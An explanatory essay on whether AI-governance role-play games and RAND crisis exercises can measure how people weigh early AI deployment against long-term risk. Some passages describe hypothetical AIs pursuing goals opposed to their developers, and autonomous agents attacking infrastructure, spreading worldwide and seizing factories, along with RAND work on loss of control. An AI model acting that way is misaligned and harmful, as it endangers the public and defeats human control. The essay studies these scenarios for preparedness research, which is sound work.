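# Simulations and games for learning how people weigh early AI deployment against long-term risk

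## What is being measured, and why a simulation might measure it

A participatory simulation is one in which real people make some of the decisions or help build the underlying model. In AI governance, these have mostly been role-play games and crisis exercises, designed mainly to train players or explore how AI development might go. The same methods might also measure how much of AI's present benefit people would give up for a lower chance of serious harm later. But measurement has different requirements, because players can learn a great deal from a game without a researcher finding out much about what they value.

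Suppose a company has trained a capable AI system and can release it now or a year from now, after more safety work. If it releases now, customers get an extra year's use of the system, some patients may get a treatment sooner, and the company and its investors earn the revenue. The risk falls on a much wider group, including people who never use the system and people too young to have a say. If the company waits, that wider group is safer, provided the safety work succeeds and no competitor releases something just as dangerous in the meantime. But everyone who would have used the system that year loses out, some of them permanently. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a loss of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

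People in industry and government already disagree about this decision. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but in September Amodei did. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). President Donald Trump refused. On the day he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

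### Preference, belief and strategy

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. A trade-off rate quantifies a preference as the amount of one good a person would give up for one unit of another. Here, it is the number of years of delay a person would accept per percentage point of risk removed. Someone who would accept a delay of at most one year to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 6% to 4% has a rate of half a year per percentage point.

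A belief is something the person takes to be true, such as how large the risk is or how much of it a year of safety work would remove. A strategy is a plan of action that takes into account what others may do.

An observer sees only the choice, and the same choice can come from quite different combinations of the three. A player who thinks only about the system in hand will accept a delay when

rate (years per point) × risk removed (points) ≥ delay (years).

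Suppose four players face the one-year delay, and each player's rate stays constant however large the reduction in risk. The numbers are illustrative.

| Player | Rate (years per point) | Risk the player expects waiting to remove | Longest delay the player accepts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient player | 1 | 4 points | 4 years | Wait |
| Impatient player | 0.2 | 4 points | 0.8 years | Release now |
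| Sceptic | 1 | 0.5 points | 0.5 years | Release now |
| Racer | 1 | 0.8 points: 4 points if no rival releases an equally dangerous system, and an 80% chance that one does | 0.8 years | Release now |

Only the impatient player puts a low weight on future harm. The sceptic cares about it just as much as the patient player does but thinks the safety work would achieve little. The racer agrees with the patient player about both the harm and the safety work, but releases early because of the rival. A researcher who concluded from the three early releases that all three players were indifferent to the future would be wrong about the sceptic and the racer.

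If a rival releases a similar system at once, the public gets most of the benefits anyway, so it also loses less when the racer waits. With an 80% chance of such a release, a year's delay loses the public an average of 0.2 years of benefit, while the racer values the risk removed at 0.8 years. A player who counted only the public's gains and losses would therefore wait. The racer must be counting something else, such as the company's revenue or the country's lead, or must believe that the world is safer with this company in front. Whether fear of a rival is a reason to release therefore depends on what the player wants from being first, and an experimenter has to find that out separately.

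The participants in the 2026 dispute mix the three in much the same way. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed the employees' statement and wrote that going slower would give "much-needed time" but that nobody was willing to stop alone. He prefers a slower pace and explains the current one by strategy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

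In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still wants to slow down but rejects a pause, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. These are roughly a strategic reason, a preference and a belief. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to matters of fact. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The two men may well fear a catastrophe equally. Anyone who compared only the delays they ask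 for, and attributed the difference to how much each cares about the future, would probably misjudge both.

Trump's refusal is even harder to interpret. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) attributes it to competition with China, which would make Trump a racer. But Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he also called AI "almost completely good" at a summit in November, which sounds more like the sceptic. His public statements do not show what delay he would accept if he believed the risk were large and China had agreed to wait.

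### What a survey question leaves out

The most direct way to learn what people want is to ask them. In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That figure could include people who support a campaign to halt all frontier development, described in the same article, as well as people who would like new models to arrive slightly less often. It doesn't measure what any of them would give up for slower development. Better survey design can fix this. Choice experiments are designed to measure such trade-offs by having people choose repeatedly between options with systematically varied features.

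The rival's behavior is a harder problem. A questionnaire can ask the respondent to suppose that China carries on regardless, or that China stops. In the real decision he could assume neither, because what the rival does depends partly on what he does, on what each side has promised, and on whether either believes the other. To answer properly, he would have to work through the whole exchange in his head, deciding each side's moves himself.

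People seem to be bad at predicting what others will decide. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting the decisions of parties to a conflict. Experts and novices alike did very poorly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When participants instead played the parties and interacted with one another, their group decisions predicted the actual decisions much more accurately. In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues make a related argument, favoring games over data-driven forecasts and written scenarios because those do not force anyone to deal with "the messiness of human decision-making".

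This is good evidence that interaction brings out something that solitary reflection misses, but much weaker evidence that a game can measure the players' own preferences. The participants were predicting other people's decisions by acting on other people's goals. Avin and colleagues likewise instruct their players to pursue the goals of the role. A graduate student who plays the president of China and presses ahead shows what she thinks a Chinese president wants, which may be nothing like what she wants herself. Roles also seem to shift beliefs. Avin and colleagues cite one experiment in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role, and another in which players read the briefing material differently depending on which side they were on. To measure people's own trade-off rates, researchers have to let them decide as themselves or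 recruit players who hold the job in real life.

### When role-play suits a decision

The policy scholar Edward Parson set out when role-play is worth the trouble. As Avin and colleagues report his view, the stakes must be high enough to justify a substantial investment in understanding the decision, while its complexity limits what standard decision procedures can do. He gives three conditions:

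1. Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
2. The options open to the decision-makers are ambiguous or poorly understood.
3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

Avin and colleagues add two more conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. The decision-makers must be in conflict, and large changes must be likely, since forecasters can otherwise extrapolate from the past.

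The release decision fits all five fairly well. It involves competing companies and governments, the change at stake is large, and many organisations would have to keep to any agreement to wait. The options also go beyond releasing now or in a year. In 2026, OpenAI delayed the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised concerns about its capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Role-play designers hope players will come up with moves like this themselves.

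The same player would make a trade-off rate hard to calculate, because the calculation needs options that are the same for every player, with known delays and risks. Parson's second condition is therefore a reason to use role-play and also a reason to expect poor measurements from it. Avin and colleagues had a similar problem with their early games, which let players attempt anything. The games covered many scenarios but made patterns hard to identify, and they later developed a more structured version, partly to study particular questions. It might make sense to run open games first to learn which options people choose, and then offer only those options in a second, more structured game.

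### Which games could measure a preference

Bartels, in a 2020 review of games that support policymaking, distinguished four kinds. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, summarise them:

- System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and of how it may evolve.
- Alternative conditions games vary the circumstances of a decision to see how they influence what people decide.
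- Innovation games look for new options that break with the status quo.
- Evaluation games judge the players' actions against a normative standard.

Alternative conditions games come closest to what measuring preferences requires, although Bartels did not devise these categories for that purpose. If the players face the release decision again without the rival, the racer waits. If everyone is told that a year's work removes four points of risk, the sceptic waits too, provided he accepts the figure. The impatient player releases in every version. These two changes separate three people whose first choices were identical, and further runs with longer or shorter delays would narrow down each player's rate.

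System exploration games mainly reveal what players believe, which a researcher needs to know to interpret their choices but which is different from what they prefer. Innovation games can supply the list of options. In evaluation games, the score measures how far a player departs from the designer's view of the right answer. To learn about the player's values, the researcher has to set that view aside and look at the choices the player made.

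Format matters as well as purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe decision games, in which participants spend an hour or two reading a prompt, answering questions about what they would do, and explaining their reasoning to the facilitator who runs the game. These games often need no adjudication, the step that turns players' actions into consequences, because the answers do not change the scenario. They are cheap and good for collecting data, but without consequences they are close to a survey with a discussion. Tabletop exercises, in which players respond in role to an unfolding scenario, take longer and usually need adjudication. A full-scale wargame can run for more than a week and take a year or more to plan. Longer formats allow richer interaction, but researchers can run fewer of them, and a trade-off rate estimated from a handful of runs will not be precise.

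### Where the methods come from

Serious games, which people play for training, research or policy design, began with the military. Avin and colleagues date the first wargames to late eighteenth-century Prussia. Brammer and colleagues, following the wargaming expert Peter Perla, say wargames really began in the early nineteenth century, when Baron von Reisswitz and his son developed a tabletop exercise for the Prussian General Staff. By the 1960s analysts were running games about nuclear catastrophes, and the national security and defence communities now use games heavily for policy analysis, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Companies also adopted the method, with competitors in place of enemy armies.

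In a separate tradition, researchers worked with the users of shared resources such as water, pasture and forest to build role-play games and agent-based models (computer models in which many simulated actors follow individual rules). These projects resemble preference measurement more than most wargames do, because the farmers and herders who took part were usually deciding about something like their own situation.

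AI role-play is much more recent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace it to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk first tried an exercise on AI strategy. That exercise grew into Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that its facilitators describe as primarily a teaching tool.

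No established research programme yet combines these methods for AI governance. As recently as 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues presented their study as the first to report results from using games to anticipate AI futures. Those results were three facilitators' reflections on what tended to happen when people played a game the facilitators had helped design. They did not try to estimate how much delay any player would have accepted for a given reduction in risk.

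## Role-play games that run through years of AI development

Most of the published evidence on AI role-play comes from Intelligence Rising, the exercise that grew out of the 2017 trial. A session usually has four to twelve players, lasts about four hours and covers ten to fourteen years of AI development. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page of the Cambridge centre where Avin developed the game, lists the organisers' three aims. They want to make extremely powerful AI and its risks feel more plausible to players, teach them the main lessons of AI governance research, and study how they think about the years leading up to such AI.

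The first aim makes preferences harder to measure. If the game works, players believe in the danger more at the end than at the start. A team that grows more cautious may have raised its estimate of the risk without changing its values.

### One turn of the game

The designers have revised the rules several times. The online version dates from 2020, and facilitators later used it for in-person games too. Its four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each team normally has two or three people. Teams have scores for military ("hard") power, soft power, cyber power and budget, as well as units of AI "talent", which represent a combination of researchers, data and computing power. A separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10.

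A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues and the introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. The players invent these themselves, so an action might be a treaty, a recruitment drive, a cyberattack or a new law.
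3. Each team assigns its talent to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances open the way to which others.
4. Each team decides what to hide. It can keep its research secret, but at least one of its two policy actions must be public.
5. The teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator resolves them all at once. Where success is uncertain the facilitator rolls six-sided dice, on which a five or a six is a success, then narrates what happened and adjusts the scores.

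Teams can take only two actions per turn, so they have to choose which issues to act on. A US team that spends one action on the coming election and the other on a cyberattack can't act on AI safety that turn, even if its players care about it a great deal.

A team can win by holding a three-point lead over every other team in one of the four scores for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing one of the two systems at the top of the tree. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that pursues goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a broad set of AI tools that together can do as much. Everyone loses if a team develops either system without enough safety or if global stability falls to zero.

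In almost every game, the facilitator asks the team that is about to deploy such a system whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, with odds that depend on the safety research so far and the facilitator's judgement. Often more than one team deploys on the last turn, and each rolls separately. If two teams each have an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that both are safe is only 64%.

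### Products, growth or safety

Players choose between near-term gain and later safety whenever they assign talent. In the example on the players' slides, developing a general language model earns a team a unit of talent, a product based on the model adds a point to its budget, and using the model for automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Safety technologies are on the same technology tree. A unit of talent assigned to safety improves the odds of the final roll, but it can't be used for anything else that turn.

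The players also have to assign all their talent every turn. A company can move its researchers from one kind of work to another, but it can't simply slow down. In an earlier version of the game, Avin and colleagues noticed that players nearly always kept putting everything they could spend on research into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved destabilising. Where the rules require players to spend all of it, that pattern is weaker evidence of what they want.

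A researcher who wanted to measure preferences might record what share of its talent each company gives to safety in each turn. That would be easy to collect but misleading, because the return on using talent to gain more talent depends on the turn. Suppose a game lasts five turns, and a company uses one unit of talent in the first turn on an advance that would add another unit. The advance needs only one success, and the chance of success is one in three. The new unit would work in each of the four remaining turns, so the average return is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33 units of work for the one used. The same investment breaks even in the second turn and returns less than one unit after that.

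A company that cared only about safety might sensibly spend its first turn on growth and do the safety work later with more people. Its early record would look the same as that of a company that didn't care about safety. The plan fails only if a rival finishes first or if safety work takes longer than expected.

The decision at the end is hard to interpret for a different reason. Say Alphabet's system has a probability *p* of being safe, and if Alphabet waits, Tencent will deploy a system with a probability *q* of being safe. Count a win for Alphabet as 1, a disaster as 0, and a safe win for Tencent as *v*, somewhere in between. Alphabet does better by deploying whenever

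*p* > *q* × *v*.

With *p* at 60% and *q* at 90%, a player who thinks a Tencent win is half as good as their own compares 0.60 with 0.45 and deploys. A player who cares most that somebody gets it right, and so puts *v* at 0.9, compares 0.60 with 0.81 and waits. Someone who plays to win, as people do in most board games, has a *v* of zero and will deploy however small *p* is.

That last attitude appeared in one remote game, after which the players wrote up what they had done. A member of the US team regretted backing Alphabet's attempt at AGI, having realized too late that another team's victory was better than everyone's defeat. The player admitted half noticing this during the game but not acting on it, to keep the contest fun and competitive. The player had also switched between imitating a plausible US administration and behaving like an altruist who had somehow got into government. This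 is one person's account of one afternoon, but any attempt to calculate a trade-off rate from the final decision would have to allow for both the wish for a fun contest and the switching between roles.

### What three facilitators remembered

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games they later wrote about, almost 200 hours of play in total. They encouraged one another to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence. They completed the form for 17 of the games. Facilitators also wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games.

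Alexander Saeri, the only author who hadn't facilitated, organised the study. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know, what had recurred, and how their own views had changed. Finally, Saeri led a session in which the three grouped their answers on an online whiteboard and discussed them.

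This is a reasonable way to collect experience, but it doesn't show how often things happened. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few", they are reporting an impression that three people agreed on. For 26 of the games, there was no form to check it against. The three people's impressions weren't independent either, since they had run some games together and exchanged lessons throughout. The 17 forms could have supported a simple count of themes, but the paper doesn't include one.

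The players were an unusual group, mainly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and two insurance companies. Most groups had heard of the game by word of mouth.

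Among the patterns that the facilitators identified, several bear on the choice between early deployment and safety:

- Companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety was. Near the end they often put most of their talent into capability research anyway, rushing to fill the gaps in safety at the last moment or trying to get governments to pay for it.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. While companies were automating large numbers of jobs or approaching the top of the tree, some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules.
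- Strong early action on safety was sometimes followed by a loss of interest, as governments turned to other goals.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced systems jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one with a lot of research capacity did not.

The third pattern is weaker than the others, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues say only that it "sometimes happens". They also report a more common shift in the other direction, from early worries about privacy and bias to later ones about catastrophe. Both could be true if players became more alarmed while governments that had already acted felt they had done their part.

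The facilitators also describe the governments' policies as often "myopic and subject to hyperbolic discounting", meaning that they gave too much weight to the immediate present. This is the facilitators' judgement of the policies. Nobody measured how the players discounted the future, which would have required offering them a series of choices between outcomes at different dates.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that no team ever delayed the final step, deploying its most advanced system, because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered the choice and many of the players knew the safety arguments well. Some teams did pause development earlier, before reaching the top of the tree, and those games often ended better. Players may find waiting acceptable when everyone agrees to it in advance, but much less so when they are one roll away from winning.

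I would not lean too hard on the word "no", though.

The remote game described above, which one of the three facilitators ran, ended with China's team spending years checking its system before fully deploying it. If that game was among the 43, the facilitators either forgot it or didn't count it as a case of delaying for safety.

### How much of the result comes from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the pattern of slow governments. They designed the game so that "companies will race ahead and generate concerns" unless governments act early, so when companies do race ahead, the result partly reflects the design. The governments' failure to act early came from the players, since the rules allowed early action.

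The same question applies to other patterns. Readers can use the paper's account of the rules to separate some of what the designers built in from what the players added.

| What recurred | What in the game favours it | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpaced governments | Companies' progress creates problems unless governments have acted first | Whether to regulate early |
| China nationalised AI companies more easily than the US did | US attempts face extra checks, such as opposition in Congress | Whether to try |
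| US policy was inconsistent | An election every second turn, which the facilitator settles partly by dice | How far a new president broke with the old policy |
| Teams deceived one another | Secret actions | Whether to lie |
| No team delayed at the last moment | Safe deployment wins the game | Whether to accept the facilitator's offer to wait |

The nationalisation result comes almost entirely from the games' design. The facilitators made nationalisation harder because they believed that American courts and politicians would resist it. It may well be harder in the real world too, but the games are not evidence of that.

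Facilitators also influence the outcome in ways that aren't written in the rules. Players describe most of their decisions as policy actions in their own words, and a facilitator decides on the spot what each one achieves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the three facilitators differed somewhat over how to handle nationalisation and how to judge the safety of an advanced system. A facilitator could also introduce a research breakthrough as an independent discovery, which might put several companies within reach of the top of the tree at once. Two teams making the same choice could therefore face different odds. The paper doesn't report what odds the deploying teams faced or what they believed the odds were, so readers can't work out how much risk anyone accepted to deploy sooner.

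The facilitators, who also wrote the paper, acknowledge that by running a game they had helped design, they pushed its stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". They received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, but roughly half the games were unpaid.

The designers reply that at least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge, which made the actions more realistic. This weakens the objection that players didn't know what companies and governments can do, but the players may still have shared the designers' assumptions about what would happen. The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and found by 2024 that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. This supports the game's technology tree, but it doesn't show that real governments would respond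 as the players did.

The debrief after the game also includes a safeguard. Avin and colleagues describe asking players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions, to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. Publishing a list of those disagreements would help show which outcomes the players found hard to believe.

These objections apply less to the players' refusal to delay than to the other patterns. The players could have waited, the facilitator usually reminded them that they could, and many of them cared about AI safety in real life. But that concern for safety also makes their refusal unlikely to show how they themselves weigh early benefits against long-term risk. People who worry about AI enough to spend a weekend at a conference on it probably don't want companies to risk everyone's lives. More likely, the role and the prize led them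 to do things they would oppose outside the game.

### The case for exploratory use

The games are still useful for exploring what might happen, because a game only has to produce a course of events that planners hadn't thought of and can then examine on its merits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it surprisingly common, for example, for one side to lead in AI research late in the game while the other led in cyber power. The side behind in research could then steal the leader's work in the last turn and undo years of careful development. A security official can ask whether a particular company could prevent such a theft without knowing how often it happened in 43 games.

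The three facilitators also changed their minds. They became more worried about a military attack by whichever country was losing the race, and more willing to accept China winning it, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. This is the experience of only three people, but it gives some idea of how running the exercise many times can affect someone's beliefs.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages Intelligence Rising, also produced *Science 2030*, in which Brammer and colleagues value the messiness of games. That messiness is a good reason to use games to find options and test plans, but not to measure preferences.

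Competition was one of the games' starting assumptions, so their results can't validate alarm about it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* nevertheless reported in March 2025 that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the reckless use of unsafe technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose a better test, in which other teams build and run their own games in other parts of the world, with other kinds of player, and compare the results. If the same patterns appeared with different rules, facilitators and players, there would be more reason to take them seriously.

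### Changing one government's attitude

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise that grew out of AI 2027, its scenario of rapid AI progress. Players take the roles of governments, AI companies and the AI safety community, and another player takes the role of the AIs. The AI player draws the AIs' goals, which may match the developers' intentions, oppose them or be mixed, and then pursues those goals against human opponents. How dangerous the AIs turn out to be therefore depends partly on the draw and partly on how well that person plays, whereas in Intelligence Rising dice determine whether an advanced system is safe.

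One player's notes on two sessions show how much the outcome can depend on a single role. In the first, the organisers made the US government far more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect it to be. The US led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the organisers gave that attitude to China instead, the other human players behaved as they thought the real actors would, and the AIs won easily.

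The player's explanation is that a US government proposing a pause has a lot to bargain with, because China expects to lose the race otherwise and will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. A worried China has little to offer a US government that expects to win and doesn't mind the risk. This seems plausible, but the sessions are weak evidence for it. There was only one session of each kind, the AIs' goals could differ between sessions, and the second began only about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which left China little time. Others involved in the second session thought a bolder China might have done better.

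To find out whether the government's attitude made the difference, the organisers would need to run both versions many times, with the same starting date and the same mix of goals for the AIs. Even then, because the organisers decide in advance how willing the government is to wait, they could learn what follows from a preference for caution, but not how many people hold it or what they would give up for it.

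### The animal-welfare version

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise to test whether animal advocates' strategies would still work if AI advanced quickly. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 and played four rounds in three hours. The organisers matched players' expertise to roles that included governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates, funders and the media.

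The game's story began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. After the second round the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese chicken in Africa but had little effect on consumers who could buy it cheaply. When the risk of war, unemployment or food prices rose, governments put food supply ahead of animal welfare. An agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed, and by the end the US and China seemed to be heading for a world war.

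The players who chose to put animals second had spent much of their working lives advocating for them. Anyone who took these choices as the players' own preferences would have wrongly concluded that leading animal advocates care more about cheap meat than about the welfare of chickens. This is a very clear example of how choices made in a role can differ from the player's own preferences, although it comes from a single session.

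Sentient Futures also reports that all three of its runs (the original exercise, an earlier animal-welfare version and then the Warsaw game) ended in conflict between the US and China. The runs had the same organisers and much the same rules, so their similar endings aren't independent findings. The organisers say that the game wasn't meant as a prediction and that its quality depended on how well players could imagine their characters' points of view. Next time they would require more of the actions to concern animals, because the AI race took up so much of the play. That focus seems to have carried over with the rules of the original exercise, which was about the race.

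### National leaders after AGI arrives

RAND, an American public policy research organisation, designed the game Tsunami to explore how AGI would affect relations between states. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), the game simulates the decisions of national leaders as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies, while also dealing with economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND draws lessons from this exploratory exercise about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

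The attention to what happens inside a society matters for the trade-off between early benefits and later risk. Intelligence Rising tends to end when somebody deploys the most advanced system, so its players never see the cures, cheaper services or higher incomes that a delay would have postponed. For them, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that another team wins. A game that continued after deployment could show players those benefits, and players could then say how many years of them they would give up for a safer system.

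RAND has also run a much narrower exercise, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a single AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it.

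## Two-hour crisis exercises with officials and experts

RAND runs its "Day After AGI" games on a platform named Infinite Potential. Players start after a crisis has begun and have about two hours to work out what a government should do. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players spend an afternoon steering AI development towards or away from disaster.

RAND first used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later one, about information warfare during a conflict with Iran, which was run six times and revised along the way. Smith and colleagues think the method might suit AGI because AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government probably won't deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through a series of crises, and they want to know what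 officials in a crisis would wish someone had prepared.

### How a session works

Smith and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

1. RAND invites 10 to 16 people on the basis of their careers and knowledge. They don't have to prepare anything.
2. In several scenarios, the players become the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The role-play is light: players represent the interests of their department, but those interests don't bind them and they needn't imitate any real official.
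3. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players ask questions, then discuss their objectives, the courses of action their staffs have prepared, and the likely consequences.
4. In the second turn the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. After another briefing and discussion, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendations.
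5. Some sessions end with "backcasting", in which players consider what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.
6. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from different runs, looking for the issues on which decisions depended, the capabilities players wanted and the response plans ("playbooks") they thought the government needed.

RAND writes both turns beforehand, so there is very little adjudication. This makes the runs easier to compare than games of Intelligence Rising, but it also means players never see the results of their advice. For example, a player who recommends confronting China doesn't find out how China responds.

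RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat each exercise with many different groups. Because AGI might affect so many areas of life, the designers thought people with different experience would notice different problems. When RAND published its first report on the games in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players per session, so an equal share of the two hours would give each about nine minutes to speak, less the time taken by briefings. According to RAND's web page about the programme, *"Day After" AGI Games*, it has now run hundreds of simulations.

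Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND doesn't claim to measure what players would give up for safety.

### One attack and several suspects

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the US government doesn't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

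In all four runs, players spent part of the first turn discussing who was to blame. Smith and colleagues report that the preferred response depended heavily on the answer:

| Believed attacker | Response players favoured | Part China would play |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
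| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Partner the US needs at once |

The US could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Players therefore also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

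A player who changed their mind only about who was responsible could move from preparing for war to seeking help, while valuing peace, safety and American power as much as before.

The same players discuss the attack before and after learning its source, but any change in their advice could be a response to other news. By the second turn they also know that the agents have spread worldwide and are seizing factories. RAND's plans for further runs come closer to a controlled comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some future players the means to identify an attacker quickly, or a version of the scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure.

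The scenario also helped to produce the report's main finding, that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker fast. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond without knowing it, so they were bound to talk about it. The players added that identification mattered so much because the best responses to different attackers conflicted, and they listed steps the government could take whoever the attacker was.

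By the report's figures, 17 of the 50 players across the four runs were officials, meaning current or former government principals or staff. Eleven of those 17 were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues don't compare what officials and analysts recommended. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as it went along.

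### The 2026 reports

Most of RAND's later reports combine more games, and several cover more than one scenario. A report on loss of control over AI draws on five scenarios, and another combines games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. Two others are *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*.

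| Subject of the 2026 report | Games | When RAND ran them | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | A Chinese influence campaign that leads to physical attacks on AI infrastructure |
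| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Various |

The reports may cover some of the same games, so it would be a mistake to add up their counts and say that 76 games support RAND's conclusions. The Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both of the larger reports, and games using the European Energy scenario may well appear in the European report too. Agreement between two of the reports may therefore come partly from the same conversations.

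### Speed against stability

The report on economic and societal impacts most directly addresses the pace of adoption. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs much faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. Income tax revenue would then fall just as people needed more public spending. Adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen this instability, but the US could lose economic and geopolitical ground if it slowed down. According to RAND, players "found no easy answer".

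The societal warfare games suggest one way the two problems could be connected. In their scenario, China runs a campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI. Players concluded that the campaign worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because its messages were convincing. If so, a government that rushed adoption to stay ahead of China might also give China more discontent to exploit. The games can't show how likely this is, because RAND wrote both the campaign and the grievances into the scenario.

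RAND's summary doesn't specify what "no easy answer" meant, and it could mean several things. Perhaps players knew roughly how much harm each course would do and found the two about equally bad. That would be close to a measurement, because someone who is indifferent between two options reveals the rate at which they would trade one good for the other. Perhaps they had no idea how many jobs would be lost or how much ground a delay would lose, and so lacked the beliefs they needed to choose. Or perhaps half the players wanted to speed up and half wanted to slow down.

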